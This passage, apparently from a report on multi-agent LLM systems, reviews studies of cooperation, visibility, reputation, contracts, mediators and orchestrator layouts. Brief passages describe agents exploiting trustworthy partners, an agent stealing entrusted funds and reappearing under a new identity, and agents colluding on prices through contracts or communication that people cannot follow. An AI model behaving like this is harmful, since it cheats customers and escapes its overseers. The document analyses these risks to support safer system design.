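The most direct test so far is the ten-agent experiment by Ilami and Heydari mentioned earlier. All the agents were copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, with the same prompt. In each of 20 rounds, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as the total in the shared pool. The researchers added observation links, which showed an agent what particular others had done in earlier rounds but not what they had earned.

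The agents played six games. Three were the public-goods game, the ten-player stag hunt and the bar game described earlier. In a threshold version of the public-goods game, contributions earned nothing until they added up to 800 tokens, after which the project paid the group 400 a round. In a guessing game, each agent picked a number, and the group tried to make the total match a hidden target. In a discovery game, agents could take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an unknown option worth 24.

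Ilami and Heydari classify the discovery game, the guessing game and the stag hunt as aligned, because doing what the others do broadly helps the group. They classify the two public-goods games and the bar game as misaligned, because what attracts each agent can harm the group. They ran each game 12 times under each arrangement of links, for a total of 1,080 runs.

### How behaviour spreads

The researchers describe the agents with a standard model of imitation, in which

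next action = (1 − κ − η) × own last action + κ × average action of the agents it sees + η × target.

Here κ is how strongly the agent imitates the others, and η is how strongly the game's feedback pulls it towards some target. If κ is 0.5 and η is 0, an agent that gave 12 tokens and saw others give 4 on average will give 8 next.

The spectral gap measures how fast imitation evens out differences across a network. If every agent adopted the average of what it saw, the most persistent difference would shrink each round by a share equal to the gap. That difference takes about ten rounds to halve with a gap of 0.07, and less than two with a gap of 0.40. A larger gap helps the group only if the behaviour that spreads is good for it.

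To check whether the agents imitated one another, Ilami and Heydari compared each agent's change in behaviour with the previous actions of the agents it saw and of those it didn't. In the public-goods game, an agent's next contribution was 0.38 tokens higher when the agents it saw had given one token more on average. The agents it couldn't see made almost no difference. Agents moved towards the behaviour of visible agents in every game except the bar game, where they tended to do the opposite of what others had done. In that game, they moved away from visible agents much less than from the rest, which may mean that seeing particular agents weakened the avoidance the game rewards.

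### How much to show

For the first question, the researchers placed links at random and varied their number from none to all 90. The scores below are group totals over the 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less. The guessing score is negative because it measures the distance from the target.

| Game | No links | All 90 links | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 | Up |
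| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | Up |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | Not significant |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | Down |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | Down |
| Bar | 192 | 125 | Down |

More visibility therefore helped or did no harm in the aligned games, and lowered the group's score in the misaligned ones. The public-goods scores correspond to an average contribution of about 13 out of 20 tokens without links and about 6 with all of them. Agents without links already knew the pool's total, so they could work out the average contribution. The links only added information about how much individual agents gave, and this seems to have been enough to lower contributions. In the bar game with full visibility, the group scored slightly less than the 128 it would have scored if everyone had always stayed at home.

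Scores changed unevenly as the researchers added links. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and was lowest with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spread free-riding but also helped agents coordinate on reaching the threshold. But scores varied so much between runs at intermediate numbers of links that the recovery may be partly noise.

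The researchers also tried showing agents the same amount of information earlier or later in the game. Late disclosure seemed to hurt in the bar game, but they treat all their timing results as preliminary because none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The split between aligned and misaligned games is consistent but rests on only six games. Its p-value of 0.05 is the lowest possible with three games on each side. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could change the results, so the effects may be larger than in a typical system.

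### Who should see whom

For the second question, Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each. One had a few highly connected hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, one was well mixed, and one consisted of two dense groups joined by a bridge. The table gives their scores in the misaligned games, and its last row repeats the earlier scores for no links.

| Network | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold | Bar |
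|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Equal links | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Well mixed | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two groups | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |
| No links | – | 9,299 | 3,628 | 192 |

The two-group network did worst in all three games, scoring between 13 and 33 per cent less than the best of the four. In the aligned games, the choice of network hardly mattered. In the misaligned games, all four networks did worse on average than having no links, so an operator should decide how much to show agents of one another before choosing a network.

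The slowest-mixing network did worst in games where spreading behaviour was harmful. Ilami and Heydari favour the explanation that the bridge between the groups doesn't slow imitation inside them, so each group quickly settles into low contributions or badly timed visits to the bar and sees too little of the other group to correct itself.

Mixing speed can't be the whole explanation, though. The equal-links network mixed fastest, but its results were nearly the same as the two-group network's in the threshold game and second worst in the bar game. The two-group network also had the most clustering and the highest modularity, and four networks are too few to show which property caused its poor results.

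The idea from evolutionary theory that clusters protect cooperators depends on neighbours copying agents that earn more. In this experiment, agents couldn't see earnings, and nobody replaced weak agents with copies of successful ones. All ten agents also shared one pool or one bar, so a generous group couldn't keep the benefits to itself. The result therefore doesn't refute the theory, though it appears to contradict it, but it is a good reason not to assume that clusters in an observation network will protect cooperation.

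### What kind of information to show

The type of information can matter as much as the number of agents it covers. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) placed 20 copies of Llama 3 70B on random networks. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours for 20 rounds and could treat each neighbour differently. They compared three fixed disclosure rules with a manager program, trained by trial and error, that chose what each agent saw in every round.

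| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Last moves of the pair | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the pair's overall records | 11% | 4% |
| Last moves, own record and neighbours' average record | 76% | 88% |
| Whatever the manager chose | 88% | 100% |

Separate tests of single decisions help explain the first row. Agents that saw only the last moves always cooperated after mutual cooperation. After mutual defection, each agent cooperated about half the time, so roughly a quarter of these pairs returned to mutual cooperation in the next round and then tended to keep cooperating. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing a partner's full record made agents less forgiving.

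Showing agents their neighbours' average record raised cooperation, even though the prisoner's dilemma is a misaligned game. This doesn't fit a simple rule of showing agents less whenever they are tempted to free-ride. A likely reason is that these agents dealt with each partner separately and could return cooperation to whoever offered it, which isn't possible in a shared pool.

The manager did best, but the researchers ran each condition only ten times, with a model that is now old. The agents were very sensitive to wording. One extra sentence changed their opening move from always defecting to cooperating half the time. When the agents saw exact percentages, they switched abruptly at thresholds such as 70 per cent, so the researchers described records as "rarely", "sometimes" or "often" cooperative. A later version in a mechanical design journal, *Adaptive Information Modulation* (2026),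 presents separating the interaction network from the information network as a general way to govern multi-agent systems.

Names and labels are also part of what agents see of one another. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told agents which model family each of the others belonged to. The agents formed factions with those that shared their label, and cooperation fell. This happened even when the researchers shuffled or invented the labels, and stopped when they removed the labels. Operators can easily withhold such labels if agents don't need them.

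### Different models respond differently

Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other models. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) give good reason to take that caveat seriously. They tested ten models, including several of the most capable, on trade, bargaining and auctions. Their study isn't a direct replication, because they varied what agents knew about each other's private values and costs rather than about past actions.

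In the trade game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time. The table shows the share of possible gains the agents achieved when they knew only how the others' values ranked, and when they knew the exact values.

| Model | Game | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trade | 72.1% | 85.6% |
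| GPT-6 Luna | Trade | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Trade | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Auction | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Auction | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Seeing each other's exact values can help agents find a good trade, but it can also lead them to demand more of the gains. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer knows the cost and bids 50, while the seller knows the buyer's value and asks 70, they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 40. In the auctions, full disclosure led several models to name prices that blocked profitable trades in this way. The two models in the table that gained from exact values in trade had done poorly with rankings, so they had more room to improve.

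The same model can also respond differently in different games. GPT-6 Sol did worse in trade when it had exact values, but its score for reaching balanced agreements in six-message bargaining rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's score on the same measure fell from 0.71 to 0.17. An operator therefore can't rely on a general rule about capable models, or on a test of the same model in another game.

Agents that share a goal have less reason to exploit what they learn about one another, but they can still influence each other's answers too early. *DarkForest* (2026), a method for combining answers from several language models, has each agent work independently, then gives the coordinator brief evidence, such as candidate answers and confidence levels, but usually not the full reasoning.

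### When agents see only similar rivals

Limited visibility can also mislead agents about whom they are facing. In *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026), Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues model players who think different numbers of steps ahead and mostly see others who think almost as far ahead as they do. A parameter p is 1 when players see a representative sample and falls as their view narrows. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, the players who think furthest ahead act as if the mean were τ/p. With a true mean of 1.5 steps and p = 0.75, they act as if it were 2.

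A guessing game shows the effect. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who don't think ahead average 50, so someone who thinks one step ahead picks about 33. A player who thinks two steps ahead picks about 28 after seeing equal numbers of both types, but 22 after seeing only the one-step thinkers, because that player then overestimates how far ahead the others think.

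In a contest where stronger rivals make people try harder, a leaderboard that shows only nearby ranks could raise effort. The paper recommends full transparency when the aim is to coordinate, and opacity when seeing rivals' prices might help sellers keep their own high. The second recommendation relies on the paper's assumption that visibility raises prices, which is not a result of its model.

A follow-up, *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), finds that visibility has the largest effect when players are most uncertain about their rivals. It also finds that a narrow view can make players who reason through the most steps lose to those who reason through a moderate number. Simulated players who saw only a noisy leaderboard behaved the same way. It is unclear whether language models reason in distinct steps like this, so these papers are more useful for suggesting what to test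 than for predicting how a particular system will behave.

### Setting the level of visibility

An operator should first ask what agents would copy if they could see one another's behaviour. If agents search for information and share what they find, copying the use of a good source helps everyone. If they draw on a limited computing budget, seeing others overspend may encourage them to do the same. The operator should also consider the effects on outsiders, such as customers who pay more when agents copy each other's price rises.

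The next step is a pilot with the models and prompts the operator intends to use. It should test several levels of visibility, such as no information, an anonymous summary, a few visible agents and all of them, and compare rough descriptions with exact figures. Testing only two levels can mislead. In the threshold game, an operator that compared no links with 70 links would have seen scores of 3,628 and 3,572 and concluded that visibility was harmless. Each level also needs many runs because scores can vary widely. In the public-goods game on the two-group network, the average score was 6,189, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1,900.

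During the pilot, the operator can check, as Ilami and Heydari did, whether agents move towards the actions they see. If they do and the behaviour is harmful, it makes sense to show agents less of what others do and to avoid dense groups whose members mostly see one another. If several levels of visibility give similar results, the one that reveals least is usually preferable, because it also protects privacy.

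If conduct is hidden, however, agents can't identify defectors and avoid them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to keep their partners within each run, so a bad record could lead them to retaliate but not to leave. The same record might be useful on a platform where agents can choose new partners, and the operator should test it under the rules that will apply. It should repeat the pilot when owners switch to new models. The operator can keep a full log for itself, whatever it hides from the agents.

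## Adding reputation, contracts and mediators

An agent can still gain by defecting when an operator chooses its partners or what it sees of them. If the network alone doesn't sustain cooperation, the operator can add a rule that makes defection less profitable. *CoopEval*, the broadest comparison of such rules for language models, tested repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models and games.

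### How the rules work

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Under repetition, the same two players keep meeting and see each other's past moves. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects in every round after that. You can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points if you always cooperate, but only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 if you always defect.

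Reputation extends this to changing partners. The system reshuffles the players every round and shows each one its new partner's recent record, so agents can punish a defector they have never met. However, a player may have defected only to punish another defector. To recognise this, agents also need to know how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. *CoopEval* tested a simple version, which showed the partner's own recent rounds, and a fuller version, which added the records of earlier partners.

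A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read in advance. A good plan here is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If your partner delegates, you get 2 if you also delegate and at most 1 if you don't. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is your best move anyway.

A contract sets payments between players based on their actions. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2 points. A defector still saves 1 point but now pays 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

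The agents in *CoopEval* designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent made a proposal, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

In theory, all four rules can sustain full cooperation among rational players, if reputation takes its fuller form and further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also stable under each rule, so we can't predict from the theory which outcome real agents will reach.

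### Results in a mixed population

*CoopEval* used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was run both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They tested every combination of models three times, except in the reputation setting, where partners changed each round.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three other games. In a public-goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pool that grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, but whoever named it gained 2 more and the other lost 2, so each had an incentive to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other chose whether to share the returns.

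The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 per cent is what players get when everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they get when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation (fuller) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation (simple) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
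| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

On average, the fuller version of reputation raised welfare from 7 to 23 per cent of the way to full cooperation, while contracts raised it to 80 per cent. These percentages measure points earned, not how often agents cooperated. Results differed greatly between games. Simple reputation worked fairly well in the trust game, but neither version helped in the traveller's dilemma.

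The researchers suggest that the fuller records did more harm than good. The evidence is weak, because they also ran the prisoner's dilemma with four other combinations of record length and chance of another round, and the fuller records did better in two of them. The gap between reputation and repetition is much larger, so an operator that can keep pairing the same agents should probably try that before building a reputation system.

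A high average can also hide an unequal division of points. With contracts in the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude's result varied a lot between runs, but an operator should still check which agents end up worse off under the contracts they agree on.

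### When better-paid models displace others

The selection simulations mentioned earlier began with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, the researchers shifted the shares towards the models that earned most, using the payoffs they had already measured. No agent learned anything or played new games.

Without any rule, average welfare fell from 7 to 2 per cent, as more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared. It rose to 99 per cent with repetition and to about 100 per cent with mediators or contracts, partly because models that handled the rules badly became less common. GPT-4o and Qwen, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest.

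A model that does well in a mixed population may not last. In one public-goods simulation with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. *CoopEval* has no equivalent results for reputation, because payoffs under reputation came from changing partners rather than separate match-ups, so it is unclear whether competition between models would improve reputation's poor results.

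### Whether agents use reputation

*CoopEval* found that agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This is a bad sign for reputation, because a good record should earn more cooperation than an empty one.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from five small open-weight models. Each agent played a single round with a stranger whose public score ranged from −5 to 5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For models trained mainly to follow instructions, the difference was 37 points. A single score may be easier for agents to use than a nested history, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show this.

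The same models did less to protect their own reputations. Telling them that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in the others. When their choices were private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect reputation score of 5 than against those with a 4, perhaps because they predicted that the most trustworthy partners would be the easiest to exploit.

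Agents can also build reputations through gossip. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), they write messages judging one another's conduct. These messages can explain why an agent defected, which a score can't, and can spread without a central record. But agents then need a way to tell honest gossip from lies.

### Seeding a group with cooperators

An operator can add a few agents that always cooperate instead of changing the incentives. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public-goods game with groups of ten. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, they chose what share of their wealth to contribute, and the experimenters tripled the pool and divided it equally. Some groups included one or two programs that always contributed everything.

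Without these programs, contributions typically started at around 55 per cent and then declined. In the baseline estimate, for DeepSeek-V3, they fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One seeded cooperator, or 10 per cent of the group, almost stopped the decline. With two, contributions rose by about 1 point a round. These figures exclude the seeded cooperators' own contributions.

Making individual contributions public slowed the decline about as much as adding one cooperator. Ilami and Heydari found the opposite effect in their public-goods game.

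A seeded cooperator that contributes 10 tokens gets only 3 back. The other nine agents gain 27 between them, but someone has to cover the cooperator's loss of 7. The other agents also seem to have taken some advantage of the seeded ones. They gave about 4 points less, relative to what they expected from the rest of the group, when cooperators were present.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the effect lasted by putting each agent in a one-off game with nine strangers and no seeded cooperators. Each agent kept only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from seeded groups did not contribute significantly more than the others, except for GPT-4.1 after playing with two cooperators and public contributions. That exception is based on only a few groups.

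The test doesn't show what would happen if an operator removed the cooperators from a running group. The agents also lost their old partners and had no future rounds that their choices could affect, and either change could have lowered contributions. Until someone tests removal directly, an operator should leave seeded cooperators in place.

Other supports may also need to stay in place. In a simulation of a shared natural resource in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), cooperation among simple rule-based agents faded after the researchers switched off punishment.

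The effect of seeding a group with cooperative agents also depends on the model. Jung and colleagues told two agents in each group of five to stay cooperative. This made the other three cooperate more if they were reasoning models, but not if they were instruction-tuned models.

### Reputation needs lasting identities

Reputation is most likely to fail when an agent can easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the temptation for an agent to build up trust, take whatever a customer has entrusted to it, and return under a different identity. If new identities are easy enough to get, losing a good reputation isn't permanent and may not deter cheating.

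Suppose a trusted seller's agent earns $10 a week more than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs eight weeks to become equally trusted. If a new account costs $5, an owner who disappears with a customer's money and starts again loses 8 × $10 + $5 = $85. Stealing any larger payment is profitable unless the owner faces some other penalty. If newcomers earned full trust after one week, stealing anything over $15 would be profitable.

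The operator can therefore limit how much customers entrust to one agent, or make trust slower to earn. It can also require a deposit that cheaters lose. With a $200 deposit, the threshold in the example rises from $85 to $285. But deposits and slow trust burden honest newcomers, and if the requirements are too strict, they may protect established sellers from competition.

The score given to new agents also affects whether agents gain by changing names. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report one another's violations, and each has a score for how reliable its reports are. A new agent starts at 2/3, and one false report lowers its score to 1/2. With standard updating, it then needs two correct reports to return to 2/3, but a new name would restore that score immediately. A lower starting score would reduce the incentive to change names, but the system would then respond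 less readily to honest newcomers' reports.

When identities are easy to create, one owner can also run many agents at once. These agents could praise each other or file false complaints against a rival, so a long list of good reviews may come from a single owner. Tying each agent's record to a verified owner rather than an account name would deal with both problems better. The operator can do this without showing the owner's name to other agents.

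### What the other rules need

Repetition requires stable links in the interaction network and partners that can recognise each other. Here too, an agent can escape punishment if it can return to the same partner under a new name. Ending a relationship can also serve as a penalty, as the experiments with people showed.

A contract can work between strangers who meet once, because it doesn't depend on a long history. But someone has to verify what each agent did and collect the payments. *CoopEval*'s games did both automatically. In a real market, the operator could hold each side's money until the work is done, but it may struggle to judge whether a report was "thorough" or a delivery "prompt". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) provides a benchmark for this kind of problem, in which agents negotiate contracts written in anything from formal terms to ordinary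 language.

A mediator requires more trust, because agents hand over their decisions to it. They need to know that it will follow its published plan, and it needs a reliable way to identify which agents have delegated. It also becomes a hub, so one fault or break-in could affect every agent that uses it. Contracts may suit owners who want to keep control of their agents, and mediators may suit agents that have no money to transfer.

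### Contracts and mediators that harm outsiders

The same rules can hold a cartel together. In the earlier example of two shops, each shop gains 1 by undercutting its rival. If both sign a contract with a fine of 2 for undercutting, each does better by keeping its price high, and customers lose more than the shops gain.

A mediator could get the same result by setting high prices when both shops delegate to it and undercutting when only one does. Reputation could also help if sellers treated rivals better when their records showed no price cuts. *CoopEval* warns that its methods could support collusion but does not test this. Its welfare scores count only the players' points, so a successful cartel would look like excellent cooperation.

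Contracts and mediators have the advantage of leaving terms that an assessor can inspect. Jurcys and Fenwick point out that collusion between AI agents may be hard even to identify when they communicate in ways that people don't. An operator that enforces contracts can refuse any contract or mediator's plan that sets prices or divides customers between competitors. This won't stop agents from making side payments elsewhere or keeping prices high without a contract.

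## Choosing between an orchestrator and peer-to-peer work

Reputation, contracts and mediators are meant for agents that can gain at one another's expense. But in many systems, one company runs all the agents and they share one task, so none has a reason to defect. These systems still fail, because agents make honest mistakes, duplicate work and lose information when they pass it on. The designer's main decision is then whether agents should report to an orchestrator, talk to one another directly or work alone.

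### Four layouts and their message counts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four layouts:

- **Independent:** each agent works alone and sends its result to a program that joins the results together.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs the workers over one or more rounds, as in Anthropic's Research feature.
- **Decentralised:** every agent sends its findings to all the others for several rounds, and they then settle on an answer.
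- **Mixed:** an orchestrator assigns the work, but workers can also exchange some messages directly.

With n workers, the independent layout needs n messages. A centralised one needs 2n per round, because each worker receives an assignment and sends a report. A decentralised one needs n(n − 1) per round, because each agent writes to all the others. Over three rounds, the totals are:

| Workers | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
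|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 270 |
| 30 | 30 | 180 | 2,610 |

A mixed layout needs as many exchanges as a centralised one, plus one for each direct message between peers. Kim and colleagues count a message to all peers as one exchange, which makes decentralised work seem to need less communication in large groups, but every peer still has to read the message.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lists lower communication overhead as an advantage of central orchestration. The table suggests that this advantage appears only in larger groups, which is consistent with the measurements. With three workers, centralised systems averaged 27.7 turns of reasoning per task and decentralised ones averaged 26.1. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, independent agents 11.4 and mixed systems 44.3.

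An orchestrator gives people one plan to inspect and correct, which may help explain why *InconLens* (2026) counts centralised systems among the most widely used. But agents without an orchestrator can run on separate devices and spend less time waiting for one another, as *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) points out.

### When several agents beat one

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, layout and type of task. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each system had the same total budget for reasoning, so adding agents left less for each one. The table shows the average share of tasks solved in four of the six task types.

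| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

The financial questions divide naturally into parts. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines what they find. The steps of a crafting task have to be done in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three steps. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The team spent much of its budget on messages, though the task needed hardly any.

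The independent layout did badly partly because the researchers had a program combine the agents' results without comparing them or taking a vote. Its scores therefore reflect unchecked work, and independent agents might do better with a majority vote.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. This held in 15 of 16 cases involving software repair and command-line tasks, but decentralised agents improved on a single agent in the office tasks, where the single agent already solved 63 per cent. The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues imply. The estimate that shows diminishing returns is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Systems still score significantly higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, as would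 be expected. The 45 per cent figure is best used as a rough guide.

The researchers also built a formula for choosing a layout. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, say that the formula finds the best layout for 87 per cent of unseen tasks. The current paper claims this only for unseen combinations within the same kinds of task. When the researchers tried three newer models on web research, the formula always selected the mixed layout, which was never the best. An operator would do better to run its own comparison that includes a single agent.

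If the budget allows only some agents to use a strong model, the workers may be the better choice. In web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With 100 questions per test, gaps of that size could be chance, but strong workers did better in all three model families.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

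The paper's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised ones by 4.4. InfoQ (2026), for example, reported that independent agents can amplify errors about 17 times when nobody stops mistakes from spreading. The factor is 7.8 for decentralised systems and 5.1 for mixed ones.

A single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. The 17-fold figure for independent agents therefore cannot mean that they give 17 times as many wrong answers.

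The current version of the paper separates two factors. The task-level factor compares final results:

task-level factor = share of tasks the team fails / share a single agent fails.

Kim and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. We can also calculate it from their average success rates, which are 46.6 per cent for a single agent, 37.0 for independent agents, 46.3 for centralised ones and 47.7 for decentralised ones. Dividing each layout's failure rate by the single agent's gives 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents, 1.01 for centralised ones and 0.98 for decentralised ones. On average, independent agents failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, while the other two layouts failed about as often as a single agent.

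The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, estimated from the text in the agents' logs and meant to measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper describes this measure in words but gives no formula. The factor is also hard to interpret, because it is highest for independent agents, which exchange no messages and, by the paper's own classification, had no coordination failures. It did not significantly predict performance by itself once the researchers accounted for other differences between the layouts. It is not a suitable way to estimate how many wrong answers a system will give.

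The paper's counts of specific errors are better evidence that checking helps. Systems in which an orchestrator or peers checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 per cent more. Independent agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for decentralised agents and 8.3 per cent for centralised ones. But more communication also creates new failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised systems and 12.4 per cent in mixed ones, and they may explain why fewer factual errors did not lead to more solved tasks on average.

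### When messages get lost or damaged

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied a different problem. They deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between agents in 100 tasks, which included online shopping, website administration and software repair. They compared three layouts:

- In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence and a final agent decides.
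- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks its evidence and decides.
- The "flat" layout is the sequential one with an extra link, which sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

When a fault occurred, the flat layout completed 53.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential layout and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. In a comparison of 1,408 faulted cases across every layout and model, changing to the flat layout fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the failures. Switching between the three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen, fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent.

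This result doesn't show that peer-to-peer work is better, because the agents in the flat layout were not working as peers. They still had a planner, a verifier and a final decision-maker. The flat layout did better almost entirely because the evidence had a second route. When the message carrying the evidence to the verifier or supervisor was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two layouts. When a fault occurred earlier, before the worker had any evidence to send, the difference was less than one point.

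The choice of faults therefore strongly affects the headline figures. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, which is where a second route helps. The comparisons also cover only cases where a fault had occurred, so an operator can't use them to estimate the gain in a system that rarely loses messages.

Agents can also recover by fetching the information again. In the website administration tasks, the researchers examined 110 runs where an observation went missing partway through and there was no second route. The agents saw the data again in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. They failed in all 28 runs where they never saw it again.

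Incomplete messages are harder to handle than missing ones because the next agent may not notice anything wrong. Among fully recorded failures, 76.2 per cent of those caused by partly missing content gave no immediate warning. A second route did little to reduce such silent failures, which made up about half of the remaining failures in the flat layout.

Zhou and colleagues tested a check that fetches the required evidence again if any of it is missing or inconsistent. Combined with resending lost requests, this repaired all 18 runs of the sequential layout when the fault damaged only the first handoff, but none when it also damaged the replacements. An operator that already has an orchestrator may therefore not need to rebuild the system, as long as the orchestrator can fetch the evidence again by a route the fault doesn't affect.

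### When a checking hub is worth having

The two studies favour different layouts because they concern different failures. If a worker misreads a company's accounts, someone has to check the work, because a second route would only deliver the same mistake again. Checking doesn't help when the worker is right but its message is lost, though a second route can still deliver the result.

A hub that checks the work can be better than no hub. Suppose five workers each do one part of a task, each part is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and one wrong part spoils the result. Without a hub, the result is right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If a hub catches 60 per cent of the errors and gets them corrected, each part is wrong only 4 per cent of the time. The result is then right with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent, as long as the hub itself works.

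But the hub can also fail, for example by garbling the final answer. If it spoils the result with probability h, the system succeeds with probability (1 − h) × 0.82. In general, with n workers, a worker error rate of e and a hub that catches a share d of errors, the hub is better if

(1 − h) × (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ > (1 − e)ⁿ.

The table shows how reliable the hub has to be.

| Workers | Worker error rate | Errors caught | Hub is better if it fails less than |
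|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 60% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 1% | 60% | 3.0% |

A hub is most useful when a task has many parts, workers often make mistakes, and the hub is good at finding those mistakes. When workers are very reliable, even a fairly reliable hub can do more harm than good.

The hub also uses part of the budget. Suppose this leaves the workers less room to reason, and their error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If the hub fails 5 per cent of the time, it now has to catch about 55 per cent of the errors to match the error rate of a system without a hub. This may partly explain the results in the crafting tasks, where coordination used up reasoning that the agents needed.

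In the same example, with the original 10 per cent error rate and a hub that fails 5 per cent of the time, the system succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time. If the workers also send their unchecked results straight to the final agent, it can use them whenever the hub fails. The success rate then rises to 0.95 × 81.5 + 0.05 × 59.0, or 80.4 per cent, which is higher than with either the hub alone or no hub. But the final agent has to detect that the hub has failed, and it won't if the hub sends a plausible wrong answer.

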